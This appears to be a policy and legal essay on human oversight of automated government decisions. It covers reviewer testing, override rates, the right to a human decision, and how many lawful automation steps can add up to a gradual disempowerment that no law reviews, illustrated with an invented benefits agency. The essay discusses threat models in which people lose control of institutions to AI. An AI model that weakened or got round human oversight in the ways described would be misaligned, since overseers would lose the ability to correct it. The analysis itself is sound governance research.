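| Rater | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Correct ratings overturned | Wrong ratings after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
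| Careful rater, good software | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak rater, poor software | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Rater who overrides at random, good software | 50 | about 2 | about 48 | about 96 |

All three raters overrode 5% of the software's ratings. The careful rater corrected every mistake, while the one who overrode at random left almost twice as many wrong ratings as the software would have produced alone.

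A regulator therefore should not treat the number of overrides as proof of whether anyone is reviewing the recommendations. A quota for overrides would be worse, because a busy rater could meet it by changing ratings at random. Green objects to calls for routine overrides because an agency that expects its staff to correct a program constantly should improve the program or stop using it.

### Measuring the reviewer

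The most direct way to measure a reviewer's accuracy is to plant test cases, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with their hidden errors. VA could write fictional claims, attach correct recommendations to some and wrong ones to the rest, and mix them into a rater's normal work. It could then measure how many of the wrong recommendations the rater catches (*c*) and how often the rater overturns a correct one (*f*). Airports already do something like this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

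The agency would need a fair number of such cases. If a rater caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 89%. That is too imprecise to rank individual raters, but results pooled across an office would show whether its reviews catch most errors or hardly any. The planted errors must also resemble the software's real mistakes, because raters who catch a missing signature may still overlook a missing medical record.

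A cheaper method is to have raters decide a random sample of real claims without seeing the software's recommendation. If their ratings differ a lot from those made with the recommendation, it is influencing decisions, even if no rater feels pressure to agree. This method doesn't show which rating is right, so somebody would have to re-examine the disagreements.

Later events don't always show whether a reviewer was right to change an automated score. Suppose a Spanish officer raises a woman's risk score, the police protect her and nobody attacks her. She may have been in no danger, or the protection may have saved her life.

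Computer logs help a little in identifying careful reviewers. Participants in the coding study who fixed hidden errors took longer and spent more time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Their typing and mouse speeds did not help identify them. An agency that measured activity by clicks could easily mistake its most thoughtful reviewers for idle ones. Monitoring could also teach staff to leave files open while they did something else.

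### What makes review better

Reviewers need enough time, though no experiment has established how much. The people who caught hidden errors in the coding study took nearly twice as long, but this doesn't prove that a longer deadline would help everyone, because some of them may have slowed down only after noticing a problem. Still, checking a complicated file probably takes longer than reading the recommendation. Nevada planned to use AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, and hoped to cut the work on each from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025). The AI would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence, and a human referee would review its recommendation, but five minutes is probably not long enough to read the transcript.

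Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the software. A rater who sees only a program's summary of a blood pressure claim cannot notice which records it left out. Green is cautiously positive about asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation. Participants in the military experiments did this, and relatively few followed wrong advice. But participants also rejected much correct advice, possibly because they had already committed to a decision. Deciding first may therefore suit cases where following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

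Feedback might help people learn when to trust a program. In the coding study, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got the same feedback, so practice may explain part of the rise. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes a less encouraging experiment, in which participants did not learn to disregard poor advice even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article proposes that the law require tests of human oversight, which seems more useful than another warning about automation bias.

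Finally, disagreeing with the software should not take the reviewer more work than agreeing. In Nevada's plan, a referee who agreed with the AI would only have to sign the ruling. One who disagreed would have to revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. An investigation could improve the software, but a referee with forty cases waiting would soon learn that agreeing is quicker. Some agencies also require a written reason or a supervisor's approval for each override, which may prevent careless overrides. These agencies could require reasons for a random sample of agreements too, so that the rule doesn't favour the software.

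### When the human decision is the worse one

Even an active and independent reviewer can make decisions worse. American judges often see a risk score when deciding whether to jail or release a defendant, and they regularly override it to detain people. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. The study found that far fewer people would have gone to jail or prison if judges had followed the recommendations, with no loss of public safety. Green adds that judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. These judges' decisions would pass almost any legal test of human involvement, because the judges had real authority and used it.

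In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that people should have a general right to have a human decide their case. He notes that European law has adopted the idea and that American law is moving the same way, especially in criminal justice, but he finds none of the possible justifications sufficient. He would instead give people a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains. If a tested model rated blood pressure claims more accurately than VA's staff, requiring a human rater would deny more veterans money they were owed.

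Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that people's bad decisions do not show that a machine would do better. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This objection is weaker for factual questions about the past, such as whether a veteran's high blood pressure began in service, which a model might well answer better than a tired rater. It is stronger when a judge must decide whether to show mercy to a defendant with a sick child, because that decision is not a prediction and no accuracy score can show that a machine made it well.

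Testing a model requires knowing the right answer, even for factual questions. If VA checked a model against its raters' past decisions, it would measure how well the model imitated the raters, including their mistakes. A fairer test would need experts to re-examine a sample of claims without knowing what the rater or the model had decided.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is more critical of Article 22. He considers several reasons for the right, from accuracy to individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. He wants the law to foster human agency in other ways and not to rely only on a person in the loop.

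A right to a better decision would be hard for one person to enforce. A veteran who is entitled to a human decision can at least ask who made it and what that person read. To prove that VA should have used a more accurate method, the veteran would need test results from thousands of other people's claims, and only VA could produce them.

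## Can many lawful steps add up to a handover that no law reviews?

Many lawful steps can add up to a handover that nobody had to approve as a whole. Courts and regulators mostly examine one statute, decision, product or weapon at a time, and each can pass review while people gradually lose control of the process it belongs to. A few rules cover accumulated changes, but usually within a single system. Lawyers and researchers have proposed ways to close this gap, and each would require money or time, or sacrifice some of the benefits of automation.

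### The argument in steps

1. Courts and regulators apply each rule to one kind of thing: the nondelegation doctrine to a statute, Article 22 of the GDPR to a decision about one person, the AI Act to a system, and Directive 3000.09 to a weapon.
2. A gradual handover happens across many statutes, decisions and systems, over many years.
3. A change can satisfy the rule that applies to it and still leave people with slightly less control.
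4. No rule requires anyone to add up these changes.
5. People could therefore lose control of most of an institution's decisions without anybody having had to decide whether they should.

The objection is only that nobody would have had to consider the handover as a whole. The result could still be good. If software paid every eligible claimant within an hour, most of them would be pleased, and a legislature might well have agreed to it. Governments also changed piecemeal long before AI, and no parliament can vote on every change in how an office works.

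### Why the steps might keep going the same way

Small changes could also cancel out, as when VA paused its project on recommended ratings, so the argument depends on a reason to expect most of them to go in one direction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments and companies need them as taxpayers, soldiers, officials and workers. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and police officers who find an order repugnant can refuse it. If AI did most of this work, governments would need their citizens much less, and people would have to rely almost entirely on elections to protect their interests.

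No one has to plan such a handover. An agency automates to clear a backlog, and a company automates to keep up with its competitors. The changes can also reinforce each other, since companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying for looser rules. Even a remedy may move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they come to depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes.

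Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence on governments is a comparison with "rentier states", which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, so limits may work better if they are in place early. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the process could end in human extinction. The argument about lawful steps doesn't depend on that claim, and would matter even if the worst result were a benefits system that nobody controlled.

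*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair objection to a forecast about all of civilisation, but it matters less for a benefits agency, which could automate most of its work with existing models.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) expects AI to move power towards the US president. He argues that the real limits on presidents have been practical, because one person can't supervise nearly three million employees, who may delay an order or never hear of it. AI could check every memo against a model trained on the president's speeches and orders. It could also produce the president's "opinion" on matters the president had never considered, such as guidance on organic labelling, and the president would check a small sample.

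Rozenshtein thinks all this fits comfortably within current constitutional doctrine. He also describes how a statute's effect can change while its text stays the same. Congress set harsh penalties for many offences, assuming that prosecutors would ignore most minor ones. If software detected every violation and started every case, the same statutes would punish far more people than Congress intended.

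The law has since moved in the direction that worried him. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal, as Caputo (2026) recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. A government run through a presidential model would not quite be the handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a person would still be in charge, but that person would have thought about hardly any of the decisions.

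Replacing staff with software also removes some informal checks. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, note that officials can refuse an unlawful order or report it to Congress or the press, and that they work slowly enough for a court to step in. AI systems would by default obey, keep secrets and act quickly. These checks are useful but unreliable. Some of the staff who ran robodebt objected to it, and it still lasted about four years.

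### An invented benefits agency

This example uses an invented agency that receives 10,000 claims a day for a disability benefit, which the law requires its officials to decide. One version of the agency is in the United States and the other is in an EU country. Before it uses any AI, it has 420 reviewers, who can spend about 20 minutes on each claim. It never dismisses a reviewer, but as AI takes over parts of the job, it stops replacing those who leave.

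It first uses AI to sort the claims by medical condition and send them to the right team. Reviewers still decide every claim, so US law hardly restricts this and Article 22 doesn't apply. The AI Act exempts software that only sorts files into fixed categories, but not software that marks some claims as doubtful. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

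Next, the AI drafts the letter to the claimant after the reviewer decides. US officials may sign text they didn't write if they adopt its reasons. Article 22 still doesn't apply, and the AI Act probably exempts a tool that only writes up a finished decision. Then a manager notices that reviewers wait several seconds for each letter, and has the software prepare it before they open the file. At first the software drafts two letters, one granting the claim and one refusing it. That seems wasteful, so it later drafts only the more likely one.

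The software now recommends decisions, although the agency may have seen the change as a fix for a slow computer. In Europe, the change makes the system high-risk and triggers all the duties that follow, but these may go unmet if no one notices it.

Reading a finished letter and clicking "send" is quick, so the agency employs fewer and fewer reviewers. After some years it has 40, each handling 250 claims a day, which leaves 1.9 minutes per claim in an eight-hour day without breaks.

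An American claimant could argue that the reviewers only rubber-stamp the model's output. If the model belongs to a vendor, the claimant could add that the agency has unlawfully delegated its decisions to an outsider. The agency would cite *Consumers' Research*, where the Supreme Court did not object to how readily the FCC approved its contractor's figures. The claimant normally couldn't question the reviewers. The White House rules on high-impact AI probably apply, but claimants can't enforce them.

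Article 22 is a bigger obstacle. Hardly anyone can consider a medical file in under two minutes, so a European court could well find that the software decides alone. The agency would then need a statute allowing such automated decisions. The AI Act requires the agency to give its overseers the necessary support, but sets no minimum time per claim.

The largest loss of control in this example comes from a series of budget decisions not to replace 380 people. No US rule described so far requires anyone to check how a budget affects oversight. The AI Act comes closer, because a public agency must describe its human oversight in an impact assessment and update the description if the oversight changes, but no authority has to approve the update.

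The agency then lets the software approve 7,000 claims a day without review and sends the other 3,000 to reviewers. In the United States this may break the statute that requires officials to decide claims, but it is hard to see who would sue. People whose claims succeed have no reason to, and courts rarely let taxpayers challenge how an agency spends money. Article 22 covers favourable decisions too, so the European agency needs a statute authorising the change, which its parliament would probably pass because nobody seems to lose. The system stays in the AI Act's high-risk category.

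Automatic approvals could improve the review of refusals. If the agency kept its 40 reviewers, each would have 75 claims a day and more than six minutes per claim. But they would know that the software had not approved any of the claims they saw, which amounts to a recommendation to refuse. And an agency used to the old pace could keep only 12 reviewers and return to it.

Finally, the AI drafts replies to people who appeal, and an official signs them. Each earlier change was easier to defend because people could still appeal. George Eldridge lost his case partly because he had that option, and the White House rules let agencies rely on existing appeals. A European statute that authorises automated decisions needs suitable safeguards, and an appeal to a person is an obvious one. If the model that recommended a refusal also writes the answer to the appeal, it may repeat any mistake it made.

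Due process is the best American remedy at this point, because a court that weighs the risk of error can look at the whole procedure behind a refusal, including the appeal, and could order the agency to hold real hearings. But the court would act only after someone sued, and it would have no reason to consider the 7,000 approvals. No one would have to reconsider the decision to cut the number of reviewers either, even though that decision had looked safe because the appeals process was working at the time.

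### Rules that respond to accumulated change

The Pentagon's directive has the best-designed rule of this kind, because officials must compare a changed weapon with the version they approved, not with its last update. But they review each weapon separately, and nobody has to ask what share of all attacks autonomous weapons carry out.

The AI Act has a comparable rule on "substantial modification", which CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains in detail. CERRE is a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Suppose someone changes a high-risk system after it has gone on the market or into use. The change is substantial if:

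- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements; and
- it affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

A substantially modified system counts as new and must have a new assessment, though the provider need not repeat tests on parts that the change doesn't affect. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties, even a benefits office that bought the system. The original provider must supply technical documents and explain known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The EU AI Act's *Recital 177* applies essentially the same test to older high-risk systems. The Act mostly doesn't apply to these systems until their design changes significantly,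 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

Adding automatic approvals would probably be a substantial modification if the invented agency's vendor had assessed its software only for recommending decisions, but it would not be one if the vendor had planned for them from the start. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for providers. A provider that assesses a wide range of future uses does more work at the start and fewer reassessments later. In a gradual handover, the only formal check may therefore come years before the agency takes the step that matters.

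Small changes are harder to classify. CERRE gives the example of a company that uses AI to rank job applicants and lowers the score needed for the shortlist through a setting the vendor provides. This may change the system's risks even though nobody has touched its code or training data. Similarly, the benefits agency could let the software approve claims at 90% confidence instead of 95%, and later at 80%. Replacing the underlying language model with a newer one is also hard to classify if the vendor's plan didn't clearly cover it.

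CERRE suggests that official guidance should list changes to human oversight among the changes that can affect compliance. The fall from 420 reviewers to 40 could then matter legally. Such guidance would be defensible because human oversight is one of the requirements the system must meet. An agency might still argue, with some support from the Act's wording, that a substantial modification is defined as a change to the AI system and that the agency's staff are not part of that system.

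Changes can also add up across systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate each patient's surgical risk and another to warn nurses if a patient gets worse after surgery. The warning system uses the risk estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms. The risk system's vendor then releases an update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned this update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. Yet the alarms may become less reliable, because their vendor tested them with the old estimates. Neither vendor has to reassess its system, and it is unclear who is responsible for the combination.

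CERRE, a centre whose members include large technology companies, proposes periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification. It acknowledges that the checks would make compliance more expensive. Providers would have to pay for them even if little had changed, and some might put off useful updates. For most government uses, providers would also carry out the checks themselves, as they do the first assessment. The checks still seem worth the cost for systems that decide thousands of claims a day.

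Public inventories are another record of the spread of AI. The US federal list for 2025 includes 445 high-impact uses, according to Caputo. Comparing such lists from year to year gives a rough idea of how fast agencies are adopting AI, but the lists count uses, not decisions. The invented agency could have the same single entry, "claims processing support", in every edition while its software went from sorting files to approving 7,000 claims.

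### Taking a power back

A legislature that dislikes the result can pass a law to reverse it. Michigan stopped its fully automated fraud findings after about two years, and Australia abandoned robodebt. Both systems were fairly new, though, and did visible harm. A system that has worked tolerably for ten years is harder to remove, because the agency may no longer be able to work without it.

Suppose a new law ordered the invented agency to go back to 20 minutes of human work on every claim. Its 40 reviewers could decide 960 claims a day, so 9,040 people a day would join a queue. After four weeks more than 180,000 would be waiting. The agency could hire, but recruits need training, and most of the people who could train them have left. Legislators would soon hear from claimants who couldn't pay their rent, and would probably let the software continue as what they called a temporary measure.

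Courts would face the same difficulty. Caputo supports strong judicial review of government AI, but warns that cancelling every decision by a faulty system could affect millions of people and overwhelm the agency that had to redecide their claims. He suggests that judges may do better to send the matter back to the agency and leave the decisions in force while it fixes the system, unless the system has systematically refused eligible people. This is sensible in a single case, but it also makes an agency harder to stop as it relies more on its software.

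Skills can disappear before the software arrives. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it and employers stop paying for the training, which makes automation more necessary. Caputo observes that the US government is shrinking its expert workforce just as it adopts AI. An agency that has lost its experts can't easily replace the software and has fewer people who can tell whether its output is right.

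### New process when the model changes

Caputo's own proposal is the most detailed. Whenever an agency relied on an AI system to make rules or decide cases, it would have to keep a "Model and System Dossier" as part of the official record. The agency would use the dossier to document the system's data, test results and every change to it, and to name the official responsible. It would also record whether a person checks each output and whether reviewers actually use their discretion. Claimants could challenge a decision by showing that the dossier was inadequate.

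A "material" change to the model would require the agency to update the dossier, notify the public and explain the likely effects. Caputo would judge a change by whether it alters:

- how often the system approves or refuses claims;
- which factors drive its output;
- how it treats different groups of people;
- its basic technical structure.

The agency would set some thresholds in advance. For example, it might treat any update that moved the approval rate by more than two percentage points as material. This would be less demanding than the full procedure for making a regulation, in which an agency must invite comments and answer them.

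In return, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had passed an independent audit. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit had missed. Most claimants couldn't afford an expert to find one, so how much they benefited would depend heavily on how good the auditors were.

Caputo acknowledges that the plan will fail unless auditing becomes cheaper relative to the systems it covers, for instance because one test can serve thousands of decisions. If the cost of auditing rises in step with the complexity of the systems, the dossier will add paperwork to a government that already has too much. An agency might then avoid updating a poor model because the update would require a notice.

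The plan also has a gap, because it requires new process when the model changes, but the invented agency could cut its reviewers from 420 to 40 without changing the model. The dossier should record the cut, but the agency would not have to announce or defend it. A simple improvement would be to add a large fall in review time to the list of material changes.

### Asking the legislature first

Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require its approval before the executive branch deploys highly capable AI. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should go further and approve individual systems for particular functions. Under such a rule, the hypothetical agency would have needed one vote of Congress before its software could recommend decisions and another before the software could approve claims without a person. If Congress did not act, people would continue to decide the claims.

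If Congress had to approve each of the 445 high-impact uses separately, it would hold more than one vote for every day of the year, on systems that few members understand. It would be tempted to authorise whole categories at once, as Australia's social security law does. Useful systems would also be delayed along with dangerous ones.

Congress would have to pass the rule, and Rozenshtein expects presidents to veto limits on their own power. He adds that the executive could read such a statute narrowly or use secrecy to avoid it. An agency might say that its software wasn't "highly capable", or that preparing a letter wasn't a new function.

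### Expiry dates

Permission to use AI could also expire unless renewed. Rozenshtein proposes this for emergency powers, which would lapse after 30 or 60 days. For a benefits system, about five years would be more practical. At each renewal, legislators could compare the agency with what it was five years earlier, instead of reviewing only its latest software update.

Renewal can become routine. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force in the United States, although the president has to renew them every year. Congress might take its own deadlines more seriously, but it could hardly refuse to renew the permission if the agency couldn't work without the software. With 40 reviewers left, letting the permission expire would stop most payments.

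An expiry date therefore needs a fallback. The law could require the agency to keep, say, a fifth of its original reviewers practised at deciding claims without AI. These 84 people could decide about 2,000 claims a day, enough to handle the most urgent fifth. Keeping them would more than double the payroll for reviewers, and in most years the money would appear wasted. Hospitals accept the same trade-off when they pay for backup generators, but a finance ministry looking for savings would probably cut the reserve reviewers first.

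### A limit on the automated share

The most direct way for a legislature to respond to the accumulation of lawful delegations would be to cap the share of an agency's decisions that software may make. Such a cap would combine two ideas from Kulveit and colleagues, who recommend tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes and discuss legal limits on AI's autonomy in particular fields.

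A cap would sometimes protect human control but harm claimants. If the law allowed the invented agency to automate only half its decisions, reviewers would have to decide 2,000 of the 7,000 claims that the software now approves. If reviewers got 8% of these claims wrong and the software 4%, the cap would cause 80 extra mistakes a day.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the incentive to get around a limit grows with the value of the automation it prevents. Companies may delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". Countries that accept limits could also fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps, though they could still give a legislature time to find something better.

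It would also be difficult to count the decisions that software makes. The invented agency's software decides 70% of claims if we count by who signs each decision. But if the reviewers send nearly every refusal as the software drafted it, the software may in practice decide almost all claims. An agency near its limit on automated decisions could have reviewers click through more approvals, which would lower the software's official share without giving people any more control.

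A better measure would be to have reviewers decide some randomly chosen claims without seeing the software's recommendation. Suppose they disagreed with the software on 100 of 1,000 such claims, but overruled it only 10 times in a similar batch where they could see its recommendation. The software would then have changed about 90 results in 1,000, and a legislature could track that figure from year to year. At 20 minutes a claim, deciding 1,000 claims without the recommendation would take all 40 reviewers slightly more than a day.
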